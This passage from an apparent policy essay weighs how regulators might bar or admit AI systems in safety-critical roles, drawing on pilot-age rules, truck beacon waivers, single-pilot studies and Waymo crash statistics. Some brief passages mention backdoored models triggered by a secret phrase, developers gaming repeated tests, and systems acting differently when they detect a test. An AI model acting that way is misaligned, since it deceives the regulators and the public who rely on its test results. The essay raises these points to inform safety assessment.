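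The exemptions produced evidence that had been missing for the pilots, showing that drivers in the programmes had safety records at least as good as those of other drivers. By 2018, 3,945 people held federal exemptions, and FMCSA replaced the ban with individual assessment. The clinician who prescribes a driver's insulin must now confirm that the diabetes is under control, and a certified medical examiner must decide at least once a year whether the driver is fit. Drivers need three months of blood-sugar records for a full year's certificate. Anyone who has a severe episode must stop driving until the clinician has dealt with the cause.

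Exempted drivers had seen a diabetes specialist every quarter, but the 2018 rule dropped those visits, so their good record was achieved under closer monitoring than later drivers would receive. The rule also kept a much smaller categorical bar, permanently disqualifying drivers with advanced diabetic eye disease because of the danger to their sight.

Insulin users had an advantage over pilots because a cheap meter can measure the blood sugar levels that make them dangerous. Congress also ordered the agency to look for an alternative to excluding them. A regulator unsure about a class of AI systems could copy the exemption programme by admitting a few, monitoring them closely and publishing their results.

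### Barring AI by technique

The functional-safety standard IEC 61508 has an entry on AI that discourages a whole class of techniques, and Europe's railway software standard, EN 50716, has a similar entry for AI and machine learning. A draft amendment of April 2026, reproduced in iTeh Standards' *Railway Applications*, explains why trained models are hard to check. Engineers normally break a system requirement into smaller ones, assign each to a component and check them one by one, but a trained model has no such chain from requirement to component. Its training data also probably leave out some situations, which makes it hard to show how much the tests cover.

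"Machine learning" is therefore a proxy for software that engineers cannot trace or test thoroughly. The proxy works well for large neural networks but poorly for the class as a whole. An engineer can read every branch of a small decision tree, even one learned from data. A small network that controls a valve using two sensors, each with 1,000 possible readings, has only a million possible inputs, so a computer can test them all. Conversely, a hand-written program with ten million lines may be very hard to trace.

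It is not true that substantially all machine-learning systems are impossible to verify. For large networks, the better argument for exclusion is that assessing each one individually is highly impractical. How to verify such systems for safety-critical use is an open question, according to Ladkin's *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems* (2024).

A better rule would classify systems by how well engineers can verify them. The ISO/IEC report on AI and functional safety does this with three classes. Existing safety standards are enough for Class I. Class II needs additional methods, which engineers can identify. For Class III, nobody has identified adequate methods. A draft for the third edition of IEC 61508, published for comment by the British standards body BSI, would cover Class I, and Class II with extra requirements. These classes track what matters much more closely than the label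 "AI" does, but someone still has to classify each system, and a system could leave Class III when researchers find a way to verify it.

The railway amendment is more cautious. It would keep the existing recommendations and clarify that the entry applies to software that performs railway functions, not to the tools engineers use to write it.

### Barring AI by country of origin

In January 2025 the US Commerce Department issued a rule against selling new passenger cars with certain Chinese or Russian software, starting with the 2027 model year. The rule covers software for automated driving and for communication with the outside world. It applies if the supplier is owned by, controlled by or subject to the direction of China or Russia, regardless of how few crashes its software causes.

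The rule uses origin as a proxy for the risk that a hostile government could order a supplier to collect data or interfere with cars remotely. Whether it passes the *Criswell* test depends on how the qualification is described. If the qualification is safe driving, the Department has not shown that substantially all Chinese software fails, and crash tests could assess each product. If the qualification is that no hostile government can give the supplier orders, nearly every company in the class fails by definition.

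The dispute is then whether independence from such orders is reasonably necessary to safety. It plausibly is for software that a supplier can update in a million moving cars at once. The Department can also authorise individual transactions, so a supplier with good safeguards can still seek approval.

American companies are increasingly downloading Chinese AI models and running them on their own computers. In November 2026, the Republican chairs of two House committees called this a security risk and recommended barring the models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, according to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026).

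A developer in China cannot update or switch off a copy that runs on someone else's computer, so remote control is much less of a worry. Origin could still be a proxy for faults planted during training, such as writing insecure code when a particular phrase appears. Assessing each model individually may well be highly impractical, since a tester who doesn't know the phrase is unlikely to find it. That argument supports keeping these models away from code that runs a power grid, but it is much weaker for a model that sorts maintenance notes for a person to read.

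A ban based on country of origin also needs a rule for mixed products. An American company may retrain a Chinese model and sell the result under its own name, and a planted fault could survive the retraining. Judging origin only by the seller's nationality would miss such a product, but excluding every model derived even partly from a Chinese one might bar systems whose behaviour depends little on the original. The Pentagon's ban on Anthropic avoided this problem by naming a single developer.

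### Barring AI by degree of autonomy

A rule might bar any system that acts without a person's approval, on the grounds that no one could catch its errors in time. Autonomy is a better proxy for this risk than technique or origin because it directly affects whether a mistake reaches a patient or passenger. Developers can also comply by adding an approval step, whereas they cannot change where they trained a model.

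A rule against systems that act without human approval would exclude some very safe machines. An implanted defibrillator shocks a patient's heart without a doctor's approval because a doctor could not arrive in time. Automatic emergency braking acts when the driver has not. Both have a narrow job, and waiting for approval would defeat their purpose.

The proxy can also miss dangerous systems. If a tired pharmacist approves every dose that a program suggests, the program is "advisory" on paper but effectively makes the decision. A rule could address the real concern more directly by barring systems whose errors people are unlikely to catch before they cause serious harm, but an inspector would find that harder to check than whether the screen has an "approve" button.

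### When individual assessment works

If a proxy is too crude, a regulator can test each system instead. Suppose 1,000 AI systems apply for a safety-critical role, and the test passes 95% of fit systems and 5% of unfit ones. How reliable a pass or a fail is depends heavily on the base rate, the share of applicants that are unfit.

| | 900 of 1,000 unfit | 100 of 1,000 unfit |
|---|---|---|
| Unfit systems admitted | 45 | 5 |
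| Fit systems admitted | 95 | 855 |
| Share of admitted systems that are unfit | 32% | 0.6% |
| Fit systems rejected | 5 | 45 |

The test is equally accurate in both columns. Unfit systems are so common in the first column that the few that pass it make up about a third of those admitted.

A regulator that accepts at most a 5% chance that a system is unfit should not rely on this test in the first case, but can in the second. It can rely on the test only when no more than half the applicants are unfit. The two ways of justifying a proxy under *Criswell* are therefore connected, because the larger the unfit share of a class, the better a test must be for individual assessment to be a workable alternative to a bar.

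A second test of the same quality would cut the share of unfit systems in the first case from 32% to about 2.4%, provided that its errors were unrelated to the first test's. But if both tests used the same simulator and it never produced fog, a system that failed only in fog would pass both.

Allowing repeated attempts makes an unfit system more likely to pass. If such a system has a 5% chance of passing each time and its developer can make small changes and resubmit it, it has a better than even chance of passing within 14 independent attempts. A developer that learned from its failures how to satisfy the test without fixing the system would need fewer attempts. Regulators can limit this by using new test cases each time and counting earlier failures against the applicant.

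Regulators rarely know the base rate for a new kind of AI, meaning the share of applicants that are unfit. They could estimate it by examining a small random sample of applicants much more thoroughly than the rest. The estimate would need updating, because weak products are more likely to apply when the test is easy. Experienced flight engineers who turned 60 had already passed years of medical checks, so few were likely to be unfit, and even a mediocre test could have been good enough. But the first AI systems to apply for a difficult job may be mostly unfit. Because the reliability of individual assessment depends on both the test and the base rate, a temporary bar on those systems could be reasonable even though some are fit.

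### Where the comparison with people fails

Congress wanted employers to judge older workers on their merits partly because forced retirement deprives a person of income and a place in society. Excluding software does not wrong the software, so a regulator can weigh the losses to developers and to the people the software would have helped against the deaths that a bar might prevent. A bar on AI can therefore be justified even if it excludes more good performers than a bar on people could. But some of those losses are very unequal, and a blind person may lose far more from a ban on driverless cars than someone who can drive.

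Examiners can also test copies of a program far more than they can test a person. For example, they can break a sensor in a simulator to see how a flight-control program responds, whereas they cannot induce a heart attack in a pilot. A regulator therefore has less justification than the FAA had for a bar that prevents anyone from collecting the evidence needed to lift it.

Some dangers can escape testing even when the tests are inexpensive. A regulator that calls individual assessment of AI systems highly impractical should be able to name the failure that such tests would miss. A fault that a developer has deliberately hidden so that it appears only when someone enters a secret phrase is a fairly easy example, but the argument is much harder to make for ordinary dosing errors because a hospital can look for them in thousands of old cases.

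## The safety level a system is compared with

A regulator that examines AI systems one at a time has to decide what level of safety to require. Suppose a program sets heparin doses, and 20 of every 1,000 patients it doses have a serious bleed or clot. That record can justify either admitting or barring the program, depending on the safety level the regulator compares it with.

| Compared with | Serious bleeds or clots per 1,000 patients | Verdict on the program |
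|---|---|---|
| The average doctor | 24 | Admit |
| A competent and careful doctor | 18 | Bar |
| The best specialist in the country | 12 | Bar |
| The average doctor with dosing software alarms | 17 | Bar |
| No trained person available at night | 45 | Admit |
| A fixed limit set by the regulator | 15 | Bar |

If the aim is simply to prevent injuries, the program should be compared with what would happen to the same patients without it. In a large hospital that already uses alarms, 17 patients would be harmed without the program and 20 with it, so it should not be used there. In a small hospital with nobody trained on the night shift, it would prevent 25 injuries per 1,000 patients. A regulator could admit the program to the second hospital only, by writing the staffing into its operating conditions. The regulator should also check why nobody trained is there at night, because a hospital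 could cut staff and then use the shortage to justify buying the software.

The best specialist is a poor comparison unless that specialist can treat everyone. The average doctor is often too easy a comparison, because a vendor can test its program against doctors working from memory, while doctors in practice have alarms to help them. A "competent and careful" doctor is partly a moral standard, since someone has to decide whether a doctor at the end of a double shift still counts, and the figure of 18 depends on that decision. A fixed limit avoids these arguments and also works where no human does the job today, but it can keep out a program that is safer than anything patients now have.

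### Four acceptance rules

Regulators build these comparisons into acceptance rules. One such rule requires an equivalent level of safety, which means showing that a new arrangement is at least as safe as the one it would replace. According to Baker Donelson's *NHTSA Signals Flexible Approach to AV Regulation*, the US road-safety agency, NHTSA, applied this rule in July 2026 to a Zoox robotaxi with no manual driving controls. NHTSA exempted the robotaxi from parts of eight safety standards because its overall safety was at least equal to that of a car that met them all. Comparing overall safety allows a strength in one area to make up for a weakness in another.

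British safety law requires risks to be reduced to a level "as low as reasonably practicable". Under the 1949 Court of Appeal decision *Edwards v National Coal Board*, an employer may stop adding precautions only when the cost of the next one would be grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. Suppose a hospital could add a second check on the doses its software recommends, at £10,000 a year, and this would prevent one death every 20 years. The check would cost £200,000 per death prevented, while British officials value preventing a death at roughly £2 million. The hospital would therefore have to add it, even if the software already outperformed every doctor in the country.

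French railways developed a rule called GAMAB (*globalement au moins aussi bon*), which requires a new system to be at least as good overall as a comparable existing one. For example, a driverless metro line removes the danger of a driver passing a red signal, but it may add the danger of a train leaving with a passenger's coat caught in the door. GAMAB allows this if the total risk is no higher than on a similar line with drivers. The standard rises over time because each safer line becomes the comparison for the next.

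The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires ministers to write safety principles for self-driving vehicles. The principles must aim for vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", and for safer roads overall. This is stricter than a comparison with average human driving, which includes driving while drunk or texting. A self-driving car could beat that average by avoiding drunk-driving crashes, yet still detect cyclists later than a careful driver would.

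### One pilot during cruise

Aircraft makers have proposed that one pilot, relying on cockpit automation, fly alone for long stretches of the cruise while the other sleeps. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) commissioned a study of whether this would be as safe as today's two-pilot flying.

In *Final report on risk assessments for eMCOs and SiPOs*, Rutten, Zon and Roelen (2025) first described how two pilots handle a flight, then went through it scenario by scenario with only one at the controls. The scenarios included a failing autopilot, thunderstorms, smoke and a sick passenger. They drew on earlier research, interviews with manufacturers, a large survey and one experiment each in Airbus A320 and A350 simulators.

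Crews dealt with an engine fire as well during the single-pilot stretch as at other times. When the stretch ended early, the experiment found no effect on crews' performance from sleep inertia, the grogginess that follows waking. Earlier research suggests that it can last 35 minutes. But crews found it hard to work as a team again after one pilot had been asleep, and pilots flying alone reported boredom. One pilot, flying alone during a medical emergency in the cabin, made a mistake choosing an airport to divert to, which the crew corrected after the second pilot came back.

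That error illustrates the loss of cross-checking, which came up in most of the scenarios about controlling the aircraft and its route. Rutten and colleagues concluded that, other things being equal, matching two-pilot safety would require a system or procedure to check the lone pilot's decisions. Manufacturers were developing aids for the handover between pilots but had not shared the details, so the researchers could not estimate how well the aids would work.

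EASA concluded that an equivalent level of safety "cannot be sufficiently demonstrated" with current cockpits. It named five unsolved problems: detecting an incapacitated pilot, fatigue, sleep inertia, cross-checks, and physiological needs such as going to the toilet.

This conclusion does not mean that flying with one pilot during cruise is dangerous. A study can show that a new arrangement is worse, show that it is about as good, or be inconclusive. Suppose lone pilots made serious errors on 3 of 40 simulated flights and full crews on 2 of 40. Those results would be consistent with lone pilots having anywhere from about a quarter of the full crews' error rate to eight times that rate. Because the idea's proponents have the burden of proof, EASA's finding is a good reason not to approve it yet, but the finding would be weak support for a permanent ban.

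European rules already let one pilot nap in the seat for up to 45 minutes while the other flies, which also narrows the difference between the options being compared. The proposal would extend the rest to between 120 and 150 minutes, so part of the question is how much risk the extra time adds.

There is more direct evidence of danger for flights with only one pilot. *Report on the preliminary safety risk identification for SiPOs* (Rutten, Roelen and van Droogenbroeck, 2025) cites American accident data from 1980 to 1989. On scheduled airline flights, pilots became incapacitated 51 times, and each time the other pilot recovered the aircraft. On charter and similar flights, there were 32 cases and 32 deaths, all in single-pilot operations. Those aircraft lacked the automation that manufacturers now propose, so the data show the value of a second pilot but not whether a machine could replace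 one.

The same researchers' figures show how much the danger depends on what counts as incapacitation. Medical incapacitation happens about 0.45 times in 10 million flight hours, but pilots in their survey reported noticing subtle incapacitation in a colleague about twice in every 1,000 hours. The survey did not define "subtle", and the answers probably include ordinary tiredness. Using the medical figure in a safety case would badly understate how often a lone pilot needs help, but using the survey figure might overstate it.

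European regulators already allow a single pilot on some small commercial aircraft, partly because a crash would kill fewer people. An airliner can carry 10 to 100 times as many passengers. A risk per flight that regulators tolerate in one role may therefore be unacceptable in another, even if the pilots and the automation are equally good.

EASA now plans to develop and evaluate the new cockpit technology on flights that still have two pilots. This avoids the problem faced by American pilots over 60, who could not collect evidence while the rule stood. An alertness monitor's missed and false alarms can be recorded while a second pilot is there to deal with them. Such flights will provide less evidence about how a pilot behaves when alone.

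### Beacons instead of triangles

When a truck breaks down on an American highway, the driver must set out warning devices, usually three reflective triangles, within ten minutes. A driverless truck has nobody to set them out. Waymo and Aurora, two developers of self-driving vehicles, asked the federal truck-safety agency to allow flashing amber beacons on the cab instead. Their nationwide request covered every company running trucks that drive themselves within set conditions, and any beacon layout "of similar effectiveness".

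FMCSA refused the exemption in December 2024. According to its *Parts and Accessories Necessary for Safe Operation* (2024), the law allows an exemption only if it is likely to achieve at least the level of safety that would exist without it. The companies had submitted two studies. In one, sponsored by Waymo, 48 people drove past a stopped truck on a test track in Virginia. In the other, Aurora recorded more than 7,000 vehicles passing a stopped truck on one stretch of Interstate 45 in Texas.

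Aurora's study found that slightly more drivers responded to the beacons overall, but fewer responded in five of the eight combinations of road shape and daylight or darkness. It tested the beacons for only about 64 minutes in total. On the test track, after a curve in daylight, 9 of 12 drivers noticed the truck when it had beacons, compared with all 12 when it had triangles. Neither study reported the weather. Neither tested a stopped truck with no warning device, so drivers might have been reacting to the truck itself. FMCSA objected above all to the breadth of the request, which would have covered "unspecified carriers using unspecified equipment on unspecified vehicles".

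Aurora sued over the refusal, and when it received a waiver in October 2025, it said it would drop the case, according to CCJ's *FMCSA grants warning-device waiver to autonomous trucking company*. A waiver can last only three months, but FMCSA kept issuing new ones.

In the letter for the April 2026 waiver, FMCSA (2026) explained why the same two studies were now enough. The waiver required trucks to operate mainly on interstates, which have few sharp curves or crests, so the beacons' weakest results mattered less. On straight roads, the difference between beacons and triangles was under 0.4%. The waiver also fixed the beacons' position and brightness, required backup power, and excluded passengers, hazardous materials, tankers and double trailers. Other companies could use the waiver only after certifying in writing that they met its conditions, and every company using it had to report crashes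 and malfunctions.

Limiting the claim to interstates reduced the evidence Aurora needed. To show that beacons are as good as triangles on every American road, it would have needed data from blind mountain bends. The short term also limited the harm if the agency was wrong.

However, FMCSA had also changed its view of the comparison. In April it pointed out that nobody had established whether triangles improve safety, or by how much, and reasoned that it was therefore enough for drivers to react similarly to both devices. This is fair in that it doesn't require more evidence for a new device than for the old one. But if triangles have almost no effect, a beacon could meet this standard without improving safety much either. A test of a truck without any device would have shown whether the beacons help, but it was missing, and narrowing the waiver did not replace it.

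The same month, FMCSA published Aurora's application for a five-year exemption, in *Parts and Accessories Necessary for Safe Operation* (2026). Aurora relied on the two old studies and on its first three months under the waiver, when 34 trucks drove over 500,000 miles without a collision involving a stopped truck using its beacons. The beacons flashed for less than 10 hours in total, so the mileage is mostly irrelevant. Crashes into stopped trucks are too rare for 10 hours without one to reveal much, though those hours do suggest that the lights work. Aurora also wanted to add tankers and double and triple trailers, and expected its fleet to grow from 109 trucks to possibly thousands.

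In October 2026, FMCSA granted an exemption that lets certain Level 4 autonomous trucks use warning beacons instead of triangles until 7 October 2031 (Garner-Bunch, 2026, *FMCSA clears way for driverless trucks to replace warning triangles*). Cruz (2026), in *U.S. Approves Beacons Instead of Triangles for Certain Level 4 Autonomous Trucks*, lists the conditions. The trucks still may not carry passengers or hazardous materials, and the beacons must come on within five minutes, half the time allowed for triangles. Operators must report certain crashes within five days. An association of independent truckers objected that the evidence did not cover enough kinds of weather, light, traffic and road.

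FMCSA replied that the studies and the new controls together ensured equivalent safety, and that beacons spare drivers from walking into traffic. It had given the benefit to drivers no weight in 2024, because the trucks covered by that request would carry a driver only during tests. The 2026 application included trucks with a driver on board, so the benefit applied to some of them. For trucks with nobody on board, the case for equivalent safety still rests largely on two studies from 2022. Five years of crash reports could strengthen that case if FMCSA compares the crashes with those involving trucks that use triangles.

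### Admitting systems that are only slightly safer

The equivalence rule would allow a system that is no safer than people, and some argue that even a small improvement in safety is reason enough to deploy a system early. Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of the RAND Corporation made an early version of this argument in *The Enemy of Good* (2017). They compared allowing self-driving cars in the United States once they were 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until they were 75% or 90% safer. In nearly all the futures they modelled, allowing the cars earlier saved more lives overall, and in some it saved hundreds of thousands more over several decades.

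Most of that gain comes later, as the cars improve and spread. If self-driving cars drove a tenth of all miles and were 10% safer, they would prevent about 400 of the roughly 40,000 deaths on American roads each year. The argument is therefore strongest if early use makes the cars improve or spread faster. If developers could learn just as much with a safety driver behind the wheel, a year's delay would lead to far fewer extra deaths. A 10% advantage is also hard to verify before launch, so a regulator that aims for that margin may approve a car that is less safe than a human driver.

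Critics reply that early crashes could destroy public trust and delay the safer cars that come later. In October 2023, a Cruise robotaxi in San Francisco dragged a pedestrian whom another car had knocked into its path. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits, and its owner, General Motors, stopped funding the robotaxi business the next year. But California also accused Cruise of misrepresenting its technology's safety, so both the crash and the loss of regulators' confidence hurt the company.

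The public may also want a much larger margin. *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self-Driving Vehicles?* (Liu, Yang and Xu, 2019) found that survey respondents in China wanted self-driving cars to be four to five times as safe as human drivers. A regulator should take this seriously as a forecast of public reaction. If launching too early caused a backlash that delayed good cars by five years, more people could die than if the launch had waited. This preference is a weaker reason to bar a car that people would tolerate, because the deaths the car would prevent matter as much as the deaths it would cause.

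A separate objection is that a system can reduce total deaths while putting some people at greater risk. Suppose human drivers in a city kill 80 vehicle occupants and 20 pedestrians a year, and self-driving cars would kill 60 occupants and 30 pedestrians. Total deaths would fall by 10%, but pedestrian deaths would rise by 50%, and the pedestrians neither chose the cars nor gained any convenience from them. The change would still be acceptable under GAMAB, which applies only to the total. Careful drivers may also lose. If their risk is 60% of the average, switching to a car that is 10% safer than average raises it by 50%.

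A regulator could require that a system reduce total deaths and leave no group worse off, but applying this rule strictly would keep out some very good technology. Early passenger airbags in the United States saved many adults but killed more than 100 children. Regulators kept the airbags, told parents to put children in the back seat and allowed gentler designs. Similarly, if a city learned that self-driving cars endangered pedestrians, it could allow the cars on motorways but keep them off streets with heavy foot traffic until the developer fixed the problem.

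## What accident and test statistics can prove

A safety level helps a regulator only if someone can tell whether a system meets it. Counting accidents works well for common harms. A trial on about 8,500 patients would probably be enough to show that a heparin program with 20 serious bleeds or clots per 1,000 patients is safer than the average doctor, who has 24. Road deaths and flight-control failures are so rare that even a long record without any may prove very little.

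### The rule of three

Suppose a system has the same chance p of failing in every trial, and the result of one trial does not affect the next. Its chance of getting through n trials without a failure is (1 − p)^n. The highest failure rate that is still reasonably consistent with a clean record is the one that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n.

This is the rule of three, and 3/n is the 95% upper bound on the failure rate. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. A hospital whose software has dosed 300 patients without a death can claim, with 95% confidence, only that the software kills fewer than 1 patient in 100. Stricter claims need much longer records:

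| Claim, at 95% confidence | Clean record needed |
|---|---|
| Fewer than 1 death per 100 patients | 300 patients |
| Fewer than 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles (the US rate in 2013) | 275 million miles |
| Fewer than 1 dangerous failure per 100 million hours (railway interlocking) | 300 million hours |
| Fewer than 1 catastrophic failure per billion hours (airliner systems) | 3 billion hours |

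The road figure comes from *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report by Kalra and Paddock. They calculated that 100 test cars driving day and night would need about 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles. Even that assumes the cars never kill anyone. If they killed people at the human rate, measuring that rate to within 20% would take about 96 deaths and 8.8 billion miles. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove a low death rate by test driving before release.

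Waymo had driven 271 million miles without a human driver by June 2026, and it accumulated those miles by running a taxi service. That record can help a regulator decide whether the service should continue or expand, but it did not exist when someone first had to decide whether to allow the cars. A rule that demanded statistical proof of a low death rate before any deployment would therefore bar every system, however safe.

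Danger is much easier to prove than safety. If a new self-driving car killed three people in separate crashes during its first 20 million miles, the chance of a record that bad would be about 1 in 700 if the car were as safe as human drivers. Where accidents are rare but deadly, early statistics can justify removing a system long before they could justify admitting it.

### Why testing alone falls short

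Aviation's target is one catastrophic failure per billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) explain in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* that a system that just met this target would still have about a 10% chance of failing catastrophically somewhere in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years, and an airliner has many such systems. Showing that a system meets the target would require three billion hours of testing, which would take more than 340 years with 1,000 copies running day and night.

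The same year, NASA researchers Butler and Finelli reached a similar conclusion in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* by calculating how long testers would wait to see a single failure. For software with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight, they would wait about 1.1 million years with one copy and 114 years with 10,000 copies.

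Faster tests help mainly when a system makes decisions infrequently. Flight controls process ten or more inputs a second, so their tests can't be sped up much. If a system made only one decision a day and each test took a tenth of a second, Butler and Finelli's testing time would shrink to about 16 months. Software that adjusts a drip a few times a day could benefit from faster tests if the testers know the right dose for each case.

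Littlewood and Strigini also estimated that a program that has run for t hours without failing has a t/(t + s) chance of surviving another s hours, if an observer knows nothing else about it. After 1,000 hours without failing, it has a 50% chance of surviving the next 1,000 and a 10% chance of surviving the next 9,000.

Finding and fixing faults brings diminishing returns, because the most frequent faults tend to appear first. In one command and control system that Littlewood and Strigini examined, the total testing time was 22 times the expected wait for the next failure by the 40th failure, and 70 times by the 130th. Each repair can also introduce a new fault, possibly a worse one, and only another long run without failures would rule that out.

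This is why safety standards rely heavily on how engineers develop software. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* quotes the aviation software standard, which gives no guidance on certain methods of predicting failure rates because nobody could trust their results. Such standards fit machine learning poorly, so regulators have to rely more on testing where it is weakest.

### Adding engineering evidence

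Bayesian inference starts with a probability based on what engineers knew before a test and updates it with the results. But engineers can rarely justify a probability for every possible failure rate. They may be able to defend a single statement, such as being 90% confident that a car meets its design goal. If they invent the other probabilities and the test produces few or no failures, those invented probabilities can determine the answer.

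Conservative Bayesian inference starts from a claim that engineers can defend and combines it with the least favourable assumption consistent with that claim. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, apply it to RAND's question. They suppose that engineers are 90% confident that a car's death rate is at least 100 times lower than the rate for human drivers. The least favourable assumption is then a 90% chance that the car only just meets this goal and a 10% chance that it is very slightly worse than a human driver.

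The odds that the car meets the goal start at 9 to 1, and 95% confidence requires 19 to 1. A car with the human death rate would have about a 47% chance of driving 69 million miles without a death, while a car that met the goal would have about a 99% chance. A clean record is therefore about 2.1 times as likely from a car that meets the goal, which raises the odds from 9 to 1 to 19 to 1. The engineering evidence reduces the distance the car must drive without a death from 275 million miles to 69 million.

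If the engineers are only 10% confident at the start, the car needs 476 million clean miles, more than RAND's figure. "95%" also means different things in the two methods. In RAND's method, it means that a car at or above the human death rate would have at most a 5% chance of passing. In the Bayesian method, it is the probability that a car that passed is good.

Nearly all of the saving depends on the initial 90% confidence, so a regulator should examine that figure as closely as the driving record. Zhao and colleagues suggest that it could come from a simple backup system that brings the car to a safe stop without machine learning, because engineers can check such a system by conventional means. It could also be based on how often similar systems that passed similar checks later proved sound. In *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, Strigini (2025) warns that expensive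 analyses used to claim that accidents are sufficiently improbable "are so often wrong". If the developer has the burden of proof, it should also have to justify its initial confidence.

The conservative method sometimes requires more evidence than RAND's. With that 90% confidence alone, no clean record, however long, can support a claim that the car is safer than its design goal. After 43 deaths, showing a death rate 20% below the human one would take about 79 billion miles under the conservative method, compared with 5 billion under RAND's.

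The records must also be detailed enough to separate different kinds of error. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) consider a monitor that can override a car's driving software. The monitor may brake needlessly or fail to brake when it should, and a log that records only "failures" mixes the two. They found that even a deliberately cautious analysis of such a log can dangerously overstate how well the monitor performs. The errors are hard to sort afterwards because a safe outcome after braking does not show that the car needed to brake.

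### Waymo's record

Waymo regularly compares its crashes with an estimate of the number human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. By March 2026, its cars had driven 220.6 million miles without a human driver. Waymo reported 94.05% fewer crashes involving a serious or fatal injury than the human estimate, or 47 fewer, which implies 3 crashes against an expected 50.4. The count includes crashes that were other drivers' fault.

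Three crashes is a small count, so chance matters. Waymo would have had three or fewer only 2.5% of the time if its true average over that distance were 8.8, and three or more only 2.5% of the time if it were 0.6. Dividing these limits by 50.4 and subtracting each result from 1 gives a 95% interval for the reduction of about 83% to 99%.

The same calculation works for the newer figures, to June:

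| | To March 2026 | To June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Miles without a human driver | 220.6 million | 271.3 million |
| Serious-injury crashes expected from human drivers | 50.4 | 57.9 |
| Serious-injury crashes involving Waymo cars | 3 | 3 |
| Reduction, with 95% interval | 94% (83–99%) | 95% (85–99%) |
| Upper bound on deaths per 100 million miles, if there had been none | 1.36 | 1.10 |

The June count could still rise, because Waymo counts a crash as serious only once it has the police report.

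This is strong evidence about serious injuries but not about deaths. Even if nobody had died in Waymo's 220.6 million miles to March, the rule of three would give an upper bound of 1.36 deaths per 100 million miles. The rate for US drivers overall was 1.09 in 2013 and about 1.2 in 2024, so zero deaths over that distance would not prove that Waymo's rate was lower.

Waymo's actual record includes at least one fatal crash. In January 2025, a speeding car hit vehicles waiting at a San Francisco traffic light, including an empty Waymo, and killed a person in one of the other cars. Counting one death raises the upper bound on the death rate from 3/n to about 4.7/n, or 1.75 per 100 million miles on the June figures. Waymo itself says it has not driven far enough to compare death rates.

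A car with so few serious crashes probably causes fewer deaths as well, unless its rare crashes are unusually violent. Waymo also reconstructed fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, and simulated its software in the place of each driver. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. But humans had caused all of these crashes, so the simulations could not reveal a kind of fatal crash that only software would cause.

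### Objections to the human benchmark

The interval above accounts for chance but not for error in the estimate of human crashes. That estimate would have to be nearly six times too high before chance could plausibly explain the whole difference in serious injuries. The objections should be judged by how much of an error that large they could explain.

Waymo's cars drive only on urban roads that the company has mapped in advance, according to Quartz's summary of a Los Angeles Times report. To address this, Waymo researchers, in papers published in *Traffic Injury Prevention*, use human crashes from the same counties, leave out motorways, and give more weight to the districts where Waymo drives most. The comparison is therefore reasonably fair for city streets, although the mileage data are not sufficient to adjust for time of day. It provides no evidence about motorways or snow.

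Another objection is that police never hear about many human crashes, while Waymo must report even minor ones. To correct for this, the researchers raise the human figure for crashes with any injury, using a federal estimate that 32% go unreported. Without this correction, Waymo's 82% reduction in injury crashes to March would be about 73%. The researchers don't correct the figure for serious injuries, so any unreported serious crashes would make human drivers look safer than they are and Waymo's advantage look smaller.

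Some of Waymo's cars are also empty, which leaves fewer people to injure. But airbags inflate whether or not anyone is inside, so empty cars cannot explain why, up to March, airbags had inflated in Waymo's own cars 95% less often than estimated for human drivers.

The objection that the company wrote the studies itself is harder to answer. Peer reviewers can criticise a method, but they do not normally recount the crashes. Waymo publishes a list that links each crash to its federal report, so outsiders can recount them, but the mileage still comes from the company. The reinsurer Swiss Re led a study that used insurance claims instead of police reports. It found that across 25 million miles, Waymo's cars had 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers overall and 90% fewer than people driving recent models. The study adds a second source of data, but it is not fully independent because Swiss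 Re worked with Waymo.

Averages also hide differences. Waymo (2026) cites Atlanta as a sign of consistency, with no serious-injury crashes where human drivers would have had about 1.2. An average driver would also have had none about 30% of the time. The results by type of crash are more informative. Up to March, Waymo had 96% fewer injury crashes between vehicles at junctions than human drivers, but only 48% fewer rear-end injury crashes.

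### New conditions, new versions and attacks

A record shows how a system performed in particular places with particular software versions. Zhao and colleagues calculate how much of that record carries over to a new city. Suppose a car has driven 69 million clean miles in one city, enough to support the claim that it is as safe as a human driver there. If engineers are certain that its death rate will be no higher in the new city, it needs no further testing. If they are 99% sure, it needs about 19 million more clean miles.

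At 80%, it needs about 170 million, far more than in the first city. The engineers' 90% confidence in the design applied directly to the first city, but the case for the second depends on a weaker belief about how the two cities compare. The same calculation applies to a new version of the software in the same city.

Waymo pools all its software versions because splitting the miles would leave too few crashes to analyse. Pooling could hide a recent decline in safety. If the newest version were no safer than human drivers, ten million miles driven by it would add about two serious-injury crashes, and the pooled reduction would still be about 90%. Waymo says it judges each new version through a separate process, with a safety case, and uses the crash figures to check that process afterwards. A regulator should ask for results by version as well as the total, whatever it requires before an update.

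Anyone who estimates risk from crash statistics also assumes that dangerous situations arise by chance. An attacker looks for a situation in which the system fails and creates it repeatedly. A vision system might misread one random image in a billion but misread a stop sign every time it carries a particular sticker. Millions of miles of driving without an attack would not reveal this flaw. Ordinary test results are also unreliable if a system behaves differently when it detects a test.

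### Faults shared by every copy

The rule of three requires independent trials. Human drivers' failures are fairly close to independent, since one driver's lapse rarely affects drivers across town, although ice or fog can cause many crashes on the same morning. But a single trigger can make all copies of a program fail at once.

If 10,000 human drivers each have a 1-in-10,000 chance of a serious crash on any day, they average one crash a day, and ten or more on the same day would happen about once in 25,000 years. If 10,000 self-driving cars share a fault that has a 1-in-10,000 chance of being triggered on any day and makes every car crash, they also average one crash a day, but all 10,000 crashes happen on the same day.

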